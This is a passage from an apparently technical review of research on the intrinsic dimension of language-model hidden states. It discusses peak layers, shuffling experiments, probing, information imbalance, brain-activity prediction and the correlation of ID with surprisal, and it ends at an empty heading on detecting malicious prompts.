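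All three corpora are in English, and the researchers chose them to resemble the models' training data. The agreement among the corpora does not show that ID would peak in the same layers for Turkish or Chinese text, or for kinds of text that are rare in that data.

Sequences of 20 tokens are shorter than many sentences, so the peak might have reflected how models handle very short inputs. Cheng and colleagues repeated the Pile measurements for OPT and Pythia with 128 tokens and obtained very similar results. One of these models has the late peak and the other has an early peak, so the test covers both cases. Baroni and colleagues extended the result to other model families using 100-word sequences. Both lengths are still far below the thousands of tokens in a long document or conversation.

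### Smaller and larger models

To compare model sizes, Cheng and colleagues measured Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-12B on WikiText. Their profiles resemble that of Pythia-6.9B, but the peak is higher in larger models. Most of the increase occurs between 2.8B and 6.9B, where the vector length grows by 60%, from 2,560 to 4,096. Between 6.9B and 12B, the vector length grows by another 25%, to 5,120, but the peak rises much less. A larger space evidently allows a somewhat higher peak but doesn't determine its height.

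In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured the mean ID over all layers in seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used TwoNN on sentences generated from a template and on text from the Pile. The mean settled in the tens and showed no significant relation to vector length. The peak can still grow with model size, because a few layers with high ID have a limited effect on the mean over all layers. In the same study, the number of linear directions that PCA needs to cover 99% of the variance rose in proportion to vector length and reached the thousands. The low values and modest growth of ID therefore do not carry over to every measure of dimension.

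The direct test of the peak's shape covers one model family and one corpus, with models of 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. It cannot show what the profile looks like in models many times larger.

### The choice of neighbourhood size

The table lists the $k$ that Cheng and colleagues chose for each model and corpus, first for the original text and then for shuffled versions. Here $k$ is the rank of the nearer neighbour, and the farther neighbour's rank is always $2k$.

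| Model | Bookcorpus | The Pile | WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 16 / 16 | 32 / 16 | 16 / 16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 / 32 | 32 / 64 | 32 / 16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 / 128 | 64 / 128 | 64 / 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 64 / 128 | 128 / 256 | 64 / 32 |
| OLMo-7B | 32 / 8 | 32 / 128 | 32 / 16 |

The neighbour ranks chosen for the original text differ by a factor of up to eight. The estimate uses neighbours 16 and 32 for OPT on WikiText, and neighbours 128 and 256 for Mistral on the Pile. Small differences in ID between models or corpora may therefore come partly from estimating it at different scales.

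The profiles barely changed when the researchers halved or doubled $k$, so the peak does not depend on one exact setting. This is weaker as independent evidence, because the test stayed within a plateau that the researchers had already picked by eye, and a plateau is by definition a range in which changing $k$ makes little difference. They gave no numerical criterion for a plateau, so another researcher might have chosen a different $k$.

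The TwoNN measurements of Baroni and colleagues are far outside this range, since they compare only the first and second neighbours. They also show the middle-layer peak. For the families that both studies cover, this is better evidence that the peak does not depend on scale than the halving and doubling gave. OPT was not among the six models, so its late peak lacks this support.

Using one $k$ for all layers could also explain part of the rise, if the plateau occurs at smaller neighbourhoods in early layers than around the peak. Cheng and colleagues show that representative layers of Pythia share a plateau on the Pile, and say they chose one scale per model and corpus for simplicity.

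Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* that the estimate also depends on how the neighbourhood size $k$ compares with the number of sequences that end on the same word. That number varies widely in ordinary text. The 64 nearest neighbours of a vector for "the" may all be other vectors for "the", but a word that ends only five sequences has at most four such neighbours. With a single $k$, the estimate can therefore reflect variation within one word at some points and among many words at others, even in the same layer.

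### Shuffled text

Shuffling the words of the corpora lowered ID in the middle layers of all five models, and the peak largely disappeared. One might expect shuffling to raise ID, because it produces combinations of words that never occur in normal text. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the three corpora, which keeps the frequency of every word but destroys grammar and meaning, and drew five partitions of 10,000 sequences from each shuffled version. ID on the shuffled text stayed low from the first layer to the last. Even on Bookcorpus, where the original peak is lowest, that peak was well above the ID of the shuffled text at any layer.

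The original sequences stop at arbitrary points, so they should end on common and rare words about as often as the shuffled ones do, and the difference in ID must come mainly from the words before the last one. When a sequence of normal text ends on "bank", the model can use the earlier words to infer what kind of bank it is, who is going there and what is likely to follow. Twenty unrelated words provide little of this information. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak depends on meaningful linguistic processing, which fits their evidence about what the peak layers encode. But shuffled text is also unlike anything in the training data, and a model might give similar vectors to all such input simply because it is unfamiliar. The shuffling test alone cannot distinguish this explanation from theirs.

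The change of scale is a smaller concern. The researchers used the same $k$ for original and shuffled text in only three of the 15 cases (see table). In eight others, the two values differ by a factor of two, which had little effect when they tested it on the original text. In the remaining four, all in Llama or OLMo, they differ by a factor of four. OPT gives the cleanest comparison because it has the same $k$ for both kinds of text on Bookcorpus and WikiText.

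Viswanathan and colleagues reproduced the effect on a small scale. They cut a 20-token sequence from the middle of each of 2,244 Pile documents, shuffled the tokens within each sequence and again took the last vector of each. The original sequences had a more prominent peak than the shuffled ones. Within the tokens of a single long text, however, they found that shuffling raises ID, so the direction of the effect depends on whether the cloud comes from many sequences or one text.

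Lee and colleagues also tested 17-word sentences that all followed one pattern, with words drawn from lists of 50. When they shuffled the words within each sentence, the TwoNN estimate collapsed in Pythia models of all sizes, in Llama and in Mistral, but the number of directions PCA needed went up. The TwoNN estimate also collapsed for sentences of other lengths. Shuffled text therefore spreads over more directions overall but varies in fewer ways around each point, and someone who relied on PCA would have drawn the opposite conclusion about its complexity. This test lacks the control described above. The original sentences always end in one of 50 occupations, but a shuffled sentence can end in any of its words. The two clouds therefore differ in their final words as well as in word order, and the difference in final words can itself affect ID.

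One dataset-level result shows the opposite. Using a different estimator, Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni found that shuffling slightly raised the maximum ID in OPT. A maximum can rise in an early or late layer even if ID falls in the middle. The five-model study compares whole profiles, so it better shows what happens to the peak.

### The late peak in OPT

OPT is the only one of the five models whose intrinsic dimension peaks late, and no experiment has yet explained why. The peak is late on all three corpora and at both sequence lengths, so its position is unlikely to be a result of chance sampling.

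Another size of OPT also provides indirect evidence. Cheng and Antonello tested how well the hidden states at each layer predicted brain activity in publicly available scans of three people listening to podcasts. In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, layer 17 predicted the activity best, at a relative depth of 0.71. ID and prediction quality had a correlation of 0.96 across the model's layers, so ID is probably high at a similar depth. In Pythia-6.9B, both measures peaked at layer 13 of 32, a relative depth of 0.41. Cheng and Antonello used the same estimator and kind of cloud as the five-model study, so their results extend that study to another OPT model but don't test its method independently.

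A possible explanation lies in OPT's feed-forward blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly it responds. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded which neurons respond in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Many neurons in the first half of the network responded to none of more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of OPT-66B, over 70% of neurons were inactive in this way. Many of the others in the first half responded only to particular tokens or short strings of tokens. The second half had almost no inactive neurons.

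This pattern suggests that OPT deals mostly with individual words and short phrases in its first half and combines them into larger units later. The midpoint of OPT-6.7B is layer 16, just before its ID peak begins. But Voita and colleagues did not measure ID or study other model families, so the match could be a coincidence. OPT is also the only one of the five models to use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to exactly zero, and the only one to add a learned position vector to each token. Its training text also differs from the others'. To find out which of these differences delays the peak, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one of these ways and compare their ID profiles.

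## What the layers at the peak encode

OPT's late peak helps test what the peak means. If intrinsic dimension (ID) rises when a model begins to represent grammar and meaning, OPT should begin to do so later than the other four models. Cheng and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing each text's neighbours across layers and models, and by training small classifiers to recover facts about a text from its hidden state. Both methods can show that high ID and a kind of processing occur in the same layers, but not that one causes the other.

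### Information imbalance

Information imbalance measures how well closeness in one set of vectors predicts closeness in another set for the same texts. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, introduced it. For each text, one finds its nearest neighbour in space A and looks up that neighbour's rank in space B, where the closest text has rank 1. The information imbalance from A to B is the average of these ranks multiplied by $2/N$, where $N$ is the number of texts:

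$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^B_{i,\,\mathrm{nn}_A(i)}.$$

The value is near 0 if nearest neighbours in A are also very close in B, and near 1 if they are no closer in B than texts picked at random. The formula uses only ranks, so it can compare spaces with different scales or numbers of dimensions.

Suppose that six texts lie on a line in each space:

| Text | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest in A (its rank in B) | Nearest in B (its rank in A) |
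|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | Q (1) | Q (1) |
| Q | 1 | 3 | P (2) | T (4) |
| R | 10 | 20 | S (1) | S (1) |
| S | 11 | 21 | R (1) | R (1) |
| T | 20 | 4 | U (2) | Q (4) |
| U | 21 | 7 | T (1) | T (1) |

The ranks in B average 1.33, so $\Delta(A \to B)$ is $2/6 \times 1.33 = 0.44$. The ranks in A average 2, so $\Delta(B \to A)$ is 0.67. A predicts B better than B predicts A because A has three separate pairs of texts, while B merges the pair P and Q with the pair T and U. Texts that are close in A are still fairly close in B, but Q and T are close in B and far apart in A. The lowest possible value is 0.33 with six texts and 0.0002 with 10,000 texts, the number in each of Cheng and colleagues' clouds.

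When one space keeps more distinctions than another, the more detailed space usually predicts the less detailed one better than the other way around. Glielmo and colleagues illustrate this with points scattered in three dimensions. Distances based on all three coordinates contain most of the information in distances based on one coordinate, but a single coordinate gives little information about the other two.

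### Neighbours across layers and models

Cheng and colleagues first measured the information imbalance from each layer to the input layer. In Llama, OPT and Pythia, this imbalance peaks in largely the same layers as the ID, so texts that are neighbours at the ID peak tend to be far apart at the input. The input vectors reflect little except the final token, so this mainly shows that texts are no longer grouped by that token. The pattern is less clear in OLMo, where the imbalance may rise again near the late ID peak.

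Baroni and colleagues also counted how many consecutive later layers each layer predicts with an imbalance of 0.1 or less. This threshold is strict, since they cite simulations in which 0.1 corresponds to two spaces sharing 90% of their features. The count dips at the ID peak, so information in the peak layers carries over less fully into the layers after them, which suggests a change in what the model is doing. However, the imbalance from each layer to the last one has no clear relation to the main ID peak.

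Between models, the imbalance tends to be lowest when the high-ID layers of one are compared with the high-ID layers of another, even if the peaks are at different depths. For example, the peak layers of OPT and Pythia predict each other's neighbours very well, although OPT's peak comes much later. The imbalance is also low for some layers outside the peaks, so models can resemble each other without high ID.

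Neighbours in OPT and Pythia also predict neighbours in the other three models better than the reverse. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that the representations of OPT and Pythia contain those of the others. OPT and Pythia have the highest IDs, and a representation that varies in more ways can contain one that varies in fewer. The asymmetry therefore does not show that the extra variation helps either model process language.

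Cheng and colleagues also tried three alternatives to information imbalance as a measure of similarity. Only one, linear centred kernel alignment, gave results they could interpret, and these broadly agreed with the results from information imbalance.

### Reading grammar and meaning from the hidden states

Neighbours show that representations change at the peak, but not what they contain. To find out, Cheng and colleagues used probes, here small neural networks with one hidden layer of 200 units. They trained a separate probe on the last-token vectors of each layer for each of five tests:

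| Test | What the probe has to decide | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Which of five length ranges the sentence falls in | Falls sharply from the start of the peak or slightly earlier |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 listed words the sentence contains | Falls after the first few layers and tends to recover after the peak |
| Bigram shift | Whether two adjacent words have changed places, as in "She the poured tea" | Levels off during the peak |
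| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have changed places, as in "He got dressed and he woke up" | Levels off during the peak |
| Odd man out | Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb, as in "She drank a cup of gravel" | Levels off during the peak |

Around the peak, the last token's vector loses information about the surface form of the text, while information about grammar and meaning reaches its full level. Cheng and colleagues suggest that information about word content recovers in later layers because the model has to choose a specific next word.

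OPT is the most useful comparison because its ID peak comes late. In the other models the peak comes early, so anything else that changes at that depth would also appear to match it. In OPT, probes can still recover sentence length fairly well until the peak begins, and accuracy on the grammar and meaning tests also levels off later. The changes therefore follow the ID peak rather than a fixed depth. But this is only one model, and a third factor could delay both the peak and the changes in probe accuracy. For instance, if OPT combines words into larger units later than other models do, ID and probe accuracy could both rise late without either affecting the other.

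In most cases, accuracy on the grammar and meaning tests stays nearly constant after it levels off. This information therefore first becomes fully available at the peak and remains in later layers. The same pattern appears in Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-12B. Baroni and colleagues repeated the tests on their six models and found that accuracy tends to reach its maximum within the peak, though they describe the results as somewhat noisy.

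The probing evidence has two other limits. First, Cheng and colleagues left out five tests from the same collection, so the conclusion about grammar rests on a narrow set. Accuracy on three of the omitted tests was near its ceiling in every layer, and results on the other two, which concern the structure of a sentence's parse tree, were hard to interpret. Second, their control cannot show how much of a powerful probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning rather than from what the layer encodes. They trained probes on randomly shuffled labels and accuracy stayed at chance, but no classifier can beat chance on new sentences whose labels are random.

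A test with simpler classifiers partly answers that concern. Cheng and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 25,000 film reviews and 30,588 online comments to identify positive reviews and toxic comments, leaving the language models unchanged. In all five models, accuracy levelled off within the ID peak and stayed high afterwards. It levelled off later in OPT, where the peak also comes later. ID was measured on texts unrelated to either task, so the match does not come from shared texts.

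### Peak height, peak onset and prediction

If the peak is where a model first completes its analysis of the text, an early peak leaves more layers for working out the next token. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared the peak with average surprisal, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. They used one data point for each of the 15 combinations of five models and three corpora.

Models whose peak started earlier tended to predict better. The Spearman correlation between the peak's relative starting depth and surprisal was 0.65 (p = 0.01). Models with a higher peak also tended to have lower surprisal, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.46, and not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.09).

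These p-values are probably too low, because the 15 points are not independent. Each of the five models contributes three points, one per corpus, and its peak starts at nearly the same layer on all three. The effective sample size for peak onset is therefore closer to five than to 15. With five independent points, a rank correlation of at least 0.7 in either direction would occur by chance about 23% of the time. OPT also has by far the latest peak, and anything else that influences its surprisal would affect three of the 15 points at once.

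Differences between corpora could contribute to the correlation with peak height, since Bookcorpus, which gives the lowest peaks, may be harder to predict. Surprisal per token is also an imperfect way to compare models that use different tokenizers.

Whether a higher ID peak goes with better or worse prediction depends on what is compared. In 2023, Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni compared many datasets within each OPT model and found that datasets with higher perplexity had higher maximum ID. In the later result, higher ID goes with lower surprisal. Both can be true, since a varied dataset could raise both ID and perplexity in one model, while better training could raise ID and lower surprisal across models. If so, a high peak alone is not a reliable sign of good prediction.

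### Semantic content after the peak

By contrast, Valeriani and colleagues had earlier found that semantic information was most prominent in the low-ID layers after the first peak in the protein and image models they studied. They measured it by the share of each point's nearest neighbours that had the same label, using 10 neighbours for proteins and 30 for images.

For proteins, the label was membership of a group of distant evolutionary relatives, with closer relatives excluded. The share of neighbours with the same label rose gradually through the ID peak, reached about 0.8 in the long low-ID stretch and fell to about 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For images, the share of neighbours showing the same type of object was highest at a relative depth of about 0.4, where the two larger models have a local minimum of ID. The largest model had the highest share, 0.35.

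They also ran a preliminary test on language, with Llama-2-70B and sentences from film reviews. The ID profile had three peaks separated by two local minima. Sentences with nearby activations most often shared the same sentiment label, positive or negative, at the first minimum, at a relative depth of 0.3.

Differences in method could explain much of the disagreement, since Valeriani and colleagues relied on nearest neighbours while Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers. For example, film reviews might vary in 50 independent ways at some layer, with sentiment as one of them. Two reviews that match in genre, length and style can then be neighbours even if they differ in sentiment, but a linear classifier can learn the direction for sentiment and ignore the other 49. If a later layer reduces the other variation, ID falls and neighbours share the same sentiment more often, even though the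 classifier was already accurate. In that case, a classifier could read sentiment at the peak, although sentiment would be most prominent in the valley.

The clouds also differ because Valeriani and colleagues averaged the token vectors, while Cheng and colleagues used only the last one. Averaging removes some of the differences between individual tokens. In a check on a different type of network, trained for image recognition, averaging lowered ID, especially in the early layers, but did not change the overall shape of the profile. This is only weak evidence that the same holds for text, where the last token's vector is also used to predict what comes next.

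The results conflict less than the words "peak" and "valley" suggest. The probes of Cheng and colleagues remain accurate after the peak, which is consistent with rich semantic content in a later valley. The valley in Llama-2-70B is also at a relative depth of 0.3, which falls within the high-ID phase of four of their five models. Applying both kinds of classifier to both averaged and last-token vectors from the same model could settle the question, but neither study did this.

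### Nested sentences and the removal of layers

Ordinary text varies in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which kinds of variation raise ID. Baroni and colleagues therefore generated sets of matched sentences that differ in one respect. They measured ID on these sentences in the same six models and compared the results with each model's peak on ordinary text.

One contrast is between joined and nested clauses. "The tutor is dreaming and the banker is listening" joins two clauses, while replacing "and" with "that" makes the second clause the content of the dream. The main dataset has 50,000 such pairs, with four clauses in each sentence. The two versions have nearly the same ID in the early layers, after which the nested sentences have higher ID. The difference begins within the peak for ordinary text or just before it in five of the six models, and considerably earlier in Qwen.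 It is usually smaller with three clauses and almost absent with two.

The sentences in each pair share every word except "and" and "that", so vocabulary cannot easily explain the difference. They also end on the same kind of verb form, which matters for last-token vectors. Because both sentences are grammatical, this comparison gives better evidence of a link between the peak and sentence structure than shuffled text does.

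Other kinds of linguistic complexity affect ID at different layers. "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" is harder for people to process than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" because a nested clause interrupts its main clause. The interrupted version has higher ID mostly before the ordinary-text peak. After the peak, the difference disappears or, in four of the six models, reverses. Baroni and colleagues suggest that it reverses because only the uninterrupted sentence ends inside a nested clause. Sentences with an ambiguous "who", as in "the friend of the mother who gave birth", have slightly higher ID than unambiguous ones at most depths.

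Information imbalance gives similar results. It stays below about 0.1 in both directions between the joined and nested versions, so their representations are very similar. But from around the peak, representations of nested sentences predict the neighbours of joined sentences better than the reverse in five of the six models. This makes sense because the nested version also specifies what someone is dreaming or doubting. Interrupted and uninterrupted sentences, which describe the same events, show no such asymmetry.

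Baroni and colleagues then tested whether the peak layers affect the models' output. They removed one layer at a time, passed the previous layer's hidden states directly to the next layer, and counted how often the model's most likely next token stayed the same. In Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Pythia, removing layers in the peak changed this token unusually often for the sentences with joined or nested clauses. In Qwen, the rise in changed predictions came just after the peak, and in Gemma it came late in the peak. Across all six models, removal tended to affect nested sentences more, but Gemma's rise was stronger for joined sentences.

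This is causal evidence that certain layers matter for certain predictions, but not that their ID does, because removing a layer removes everything it does instead of changing only its dimension. The other two contrasts showed no comparable dip at the peak, so the peak layers are not especially important for all sentences. Removing a layer can also change a prediction without making it worse. Baroni and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and leave the mechanism linking ID to complexity for future work. Cheng and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which would restrict the dimension of particular layers and observe what the model can no longer do.

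### Predicting brain activity

Researchers can also use brain scans to measure what a layer contains, without relying on a list of linguistic tests. Cheng and Antonello used a linear model to predict activity at each point in podcast listeners' brains from each layer's hidden states.

As in OPT-1.3B, ID correlated strongly with prediction quality in the other models tested (0.91 for OPT-125M, 0.85 for OPT-13B and 0.90 for Pythia-6.9B). The middle layers predicted brain activity best, although the last layers are better at predicting the next token. Cheng and Antonello conclude that abstract features of language, rather than next-word prediction as such, account for most of the similarity between models and brains. The correlation depends on the measure of dimension. With the participation ratio, which measures how evenly variance is spread over straight directions, it was −0.05 for Pythia.

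The layers with high ID are not the best predictors for every kind of brain activity. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used image captions to predict responses in visual areas of the brain. In the language models Qwen3 and KaLM, the layers after the high-ID phase predicted these responses best.

The follow-up study, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, tested whether high ID itself improves predictions of brain activity. The researchers assigned a random vector to each word and passed it through fixed random functions, which produced features with high ID but without any learned knowledge of language. The correlation between predicted and actual activity levelled off at about 0.04, even when ID exceeded 150. The best layers of trained models had lower ID and correlations above 0.1. High ID alone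 is therefore not enough to predict brain activity well. The researchers regard it as a by-product of learning rich features of language.

They also trained a speech model, WavLM, to predict brain activity better. This raised its ID and made word meanings easier to recover from its hidden states. When they instead trained WavLM to match the hidden states of Llama-3-8B, it also predicted brain activity better and word meanings became easier to recover, but its ID did not rise. A model's representations can therefore become richer in meaning without an increase in ID.

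## Measuring the tokens of a single prompt

A dataset-level cloud cannot show how the tokens within a text relate to one another, so Viswanathan and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension (ID) of prompt-level clouds, each containing all the tokens of a single text. ID peaked here too, but shuffling the words raised the peak instead of lowering it.

### Tokens as interacting particles

The study builds on a mathematical picture of a transformer as a system of moving particles. Each token is a particle, its hidden state is its position, and each layer is a step in time. In a simplified model, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, write the motion of token $i$ as

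$$\dot{x}_i = P_i\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\beta\langle x_i, x_j\rangle}\, x_j\right).$$

Every vector has length 1, so the tokens move on a sphere. The sum is a weighted average of all $N$ tokens, with more weight on those that point in a similar direction to token $i$. $\beta$ sets how much more weight they get. $Z_i$ makes the weights add up to 1, and $P_i$ keeps only the part of the movement along the sphere.

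In this model, each token's movement depends on the whole cloud of tokens in the text, which is the reason to measure that cloud. Last tokens from different texts never influence one another, because a language model processes each text separately.

The theory mainly predicts that the tokens eventually merge into a single point, often after a long period in several clusters. It does not predict a peak in ID, which stays the same when a cloud shrinks evenly. The simplified model also omits feed-forward blocks and uses the same attention weights in every layer. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025), a more recent account, leaves out causal masking, the rule in OPT and Pythia that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves a similar merging result with masking, but a token's movement then depends on its place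 in the sequence as well as on the cloud.

### The profile of one text

Viswanathan and colleagues used GRIDE to estimate intrinsic dimension in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, on their 2,244 Pile texts of 1,024 tokens each. The estimates use each token's second and fourth nearest neighbours. This neighbourhood is much smaller than in the five-model study, but each cloud also has only about a tenth as many points. In six texts run through Llama, the density around a typical token stayed roughly constant out to about 20 neighbours, which supports the choice of a small neighbourhood.

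They also tested whether the distance ratios follow the distribution that the estimator assumes. For the first and second neighbours in one text, the plot was a straight line at every layer, as expected. For the second and fourth neighbours it was not straight, and they concluded that this case needs a more sophisticated test. But the log ratio for these neighbours is a sum of two exponential variables, so the plot should curve even when the assumptions hold, and the curve is not evidence against GRIDE.

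ID peaks in the early to middle layers. Two other estimators gave similar results in Llama: expected simplex skewness (ESS), computed with 10 neighbours, and the tight local estimator (TLE), computed with 20, which uses all the distances within a neighbourhood. For OPT, only one text's profile is plotted. It peaks at around layer 20, within the range of OPT's dataset-level peak. If other texts behave the same way, OPT's late peak is not specific to last tokens or to short sequences.

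### Shuffling a text in blocks

Viswanathan and colleagues disrupt a text to varying degrees by cutting it into $4^S$ equal blocks and shuffling the blocks. The tokens inside each block keep their order.

| Shuffle index $S$ | Blocks | Tokens per block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 1 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 4 | 256 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 |
| 5 (fully shuffled) | 1,024 | 1 |

At $S = 1$ the text reads normally except at three joins. At $S = 4$ only short phrases remain intact. The BLEU score between the shuffled and original texts, which is based on the short word sequences they share, was still 0.86 at $S = 3$, then fell to 0.42 at $S = 4$ and 0.03 at $S = 5$.

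In Llama, the ID peak of a scientific paper from the Pile grew higher as $S$ increased. The average peak over all 2,244 texts was also higher for fully shuffled text than for the originals with all three estimators. Six texts in each of Llama, Mistral and Pythia behaved similarly, with each shuffled profile averaged over 20 random orders.

This comparison controls for vocabulary better than the dataset-level one because the original and shuffled texts contain exactly the same tokens. Llama, Mistral and Pythia add no position vectors to the residual stream, so the two versions also have the same cloud at layer 0, and any later difference must come from how the model handles order and context. In the simplified particle model, reordering the tokens only changes which point belongs to which token and leaves the cloud the same at every layer, as a remark by Geshkovski and colleagues implies.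 The effect of shuffling therefore depends on features the simplified model lacks, such as position information and causal masking.

An earlier version of the study, *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025), also reports that token vectors point in more similar directions on average in shuffled text than in unshuffled text. Around the ID peak, tokens in shuffled text also keep fewer of the same neighbours from one layer to the next. The vectors can thus become more aligned overall while varying in more ways locally.

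Viswanathan and colleagues also replaced between 10% and 100% of the words in Wikipedia texts with random ones. ID in Llama rose with the share of replaced words, with a clear increase already at 10%, and usually levelled off between 40% and 60%. They take this as evidence that ID reflects degrees of coherence. But random replacement also removes repeated words, which could raise ID alone. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) found that single texts have higher ID when their vocabulary is more varied and lower ID when their neighbouring sentences share more words. Shuffling is better evidence that coherence matters because it leaves the overall vocabulary unchanged.

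### Why the two shuffling results do not conflict

The dataset-level and prompt-level experiments differ in both the cloud and the shuffling. The shuffled sequences of Cheng and colleagues mix words from unrelated documents, whereas block shuffling keeps a text's own words together. The results so far are:

| Cloud | Shuffling | Effect on the ID peak |
|---|---|---|
| Last tokens of many sequences | Across a whole corpus | Largely disappears |
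| Last tokens of many sequences | Within each 20-token sequence | Becomes less prominent |
| All tokens of one text | Within the text | Becomes higher |

The middle row, from the small 20-token test by Viswanathan and colleagues, is the most informative because it uses the same texts as the prompt-level measurements and keeps each sequence's own words. The difference in shuffling method therefore cannot explain the opposite results on its own. The type of cloud is the most likely reason, although the text length also changed, from 20 tokens to 1,024. No one has reported the remaining combination, a prompt-level cloud of words drawn from a shuffled corpus. The closest test replaced every word in a text, which also raised ID.

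The experiments establish the pattern but do not explain it. Viswanathan and colleagues propose that the tokens of a single text share a subject, which limits how they can vary, and that shuffling weakens this shared content. They cite *Unsupervised detection of semantic correlations in big data* (Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio, 2024), which studied Pythia-410M and OPT-350M. It treated each text as one point made up of all its tokens' activations, and kept only whether each activation was positive or negative. In the last layer, the dimension per activation fell steadily as the texts grew longer, which suggests that later tokens add less independent variation. When the researchers joined the first 150 tokens of one text to 150 tokens of an unrelated one, the dimension per activation stopped falling at the join.

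This supports the idea that related content lowers dimension, but it does not directly test the tokens of a single text, because each point in the cloud represents a separate text. The effect of the join also did not appear in the GRIDE estimates, because GRIDE underestimates the very high dimensions of such clouds.

The explanation for the dataset-level result is less convincing. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the last tokens of shuffled sequences have lower ID because they share less content, but elsewhere in the paper they treat a lack of shared content as a reason for high ID. A more consistent explanation is that shuffling removes the contextual information that makes last tokens differ, as in the earlier example of "bank". Researchers could test this by adding more coherent context before the same final word and measuring whether the dataset-level ID rises.

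### Texts that are harder to predict have higher ID

Across the 2,244 texts, the logarithm of ID correlates positively with average surprisal in all four models, starting in the early layers. The correlation holds when ID is estimated with GRIDE at three neighbourhood sizes and, in Llama, also with ESS and TLE.

The prompt-level correlation is stronger than the dataset-level correlation in OPT-6.7B. With TwoNN, the rank correlation is 0.69 across single texts, compared with a non-significant 0.13 in the data of Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni. With neighbours 4 and 8, the prompt-level correlation rises to 0.73. However, the two correlations measure different things, since the dataset-level one compares fewer than 30 datasets and the prompt-level one compares individual texts.

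ID in an early layer is related to surprisal, even though surprisal depends on the model's final output. Viswanathan and colleagues note that texts with high ID in one layer tend to have high ID in the last layer too, with a correlation above 0.6. Early ID could therefore be related to surprisal because some property of the text affects both. Repetition is an obvious candidate, since repetitive texts are easier to predict and, according to Pedashenko and colleagues, tend to have low ID. Genre is another, since the Pile mixes code, research papers, fiction and other material, and Pedashenko and colleagues measured average IDs of about 8 for scientific writing and up to 10.5 for informal writing and fiction. Comparing texts of the same genre with similar amounts of repetition would show how much of the correlation between early ID and surprisal remains.

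### From logits to entropy

Viswanathan and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the correlation, based on the last layer. The step from the final hidden states to the logits (the scores for the vocabulary entries) is linear, so it should largely preserve ID. They found a correlation of 0.98 between the log ID of the last layer and that of the logits.

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The entropy of these probabilities is the average surprisal the next token would have if it were drawn from them. In Llama, the log ID of a text's logits had a correlation of 0.6 with the text's average entropy, so log ID accounts for about 36% of the variation in average entropy. Average entropy was close to average surprisal, which requires both many tokens and well-calibrated probabilities. An overconfident model would have lower average entropy than average surprisal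 however long the text.

The link between ID and entropy is the difficult step, and they derive it exactly only for a toy case. Suppose that $K$ tokens are possible and that every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. The expected entropy, measured with natural logarithms, is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{K} \approx \ln K - 0.42.$$

This sum is 1.93 for 10 possible tokens and 4.19 for 100. The $K$ probabilities must add up to 1, so they vary in $K-1$ dimensions. For large $K$, expected entropy therefore grows as the logarithm of the number of dimensions.

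In this example, adding a dimension always adds a possible next token, so entropy could be rising only because there are more options. Real logits form a curved cloud with an ID of around 10, even though the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, and the number of likely tokens can change while the ID stays the same. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that a general proof is missing.

Pedashenko and colleagues show that no general rule can determine entropy from ID alone. Multiplying every hidden state by 10 leaves the cloud's ID unchanged but concentrates the probabilities on the highest-scoring token, which lowers entropy. They also point out that giving a flat sheet a very slight thickness raises its dimension from 2 to 3 but barely changes its average entropy. ID and entropy could still correlate reliably in trained models, where the final normalisation largely fixes the length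 of each vector. Pedashenko and colleagues also acknowledge that training and architecture restrict the clouds that occur in practice.

The measurements by Pedashenko and colleagues challenge this more directly. They used persistent homology dimension, which estimates ID from how the length of the shortest network connecting the points grows with the number of points. On texts of at least 150 tokens, ID correlated with total cross-entropy, but the correlation almost disappeared when they divided cross-entropy by text length. Length cannot explain the positive result of Viswanathan and colleagues, who used equally long texts and average surprisal. The two studies also used different models, texts and estimators, and Pedashenko and colleagues excluded texts with an estimated ID below 2 or above 18. Applying both estimators to the same equally long texts would show which of these differences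 matters.

The argument from logits also does not extend easily to earlier layers. Viswanathan and colleagues used the tuned lens, a set of trained linear maps that turn each layer's hidden states into next-token predictions. In Pythia, the correlation between ID and the entropy of these predictions was above 0.5 from the middle layers onward. In Llama the correlation was about −0.5 around layer 20, and in both Llama and OPT it became positive only in the late layers. Higher ID in Llama's middle layers therefore goes with greater uncertainty in the final output but less uncertainty in the tuned lens's predictions from those layers. Viswanathan and colleagues do not explain this difference.

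### Detecting malicious prompts

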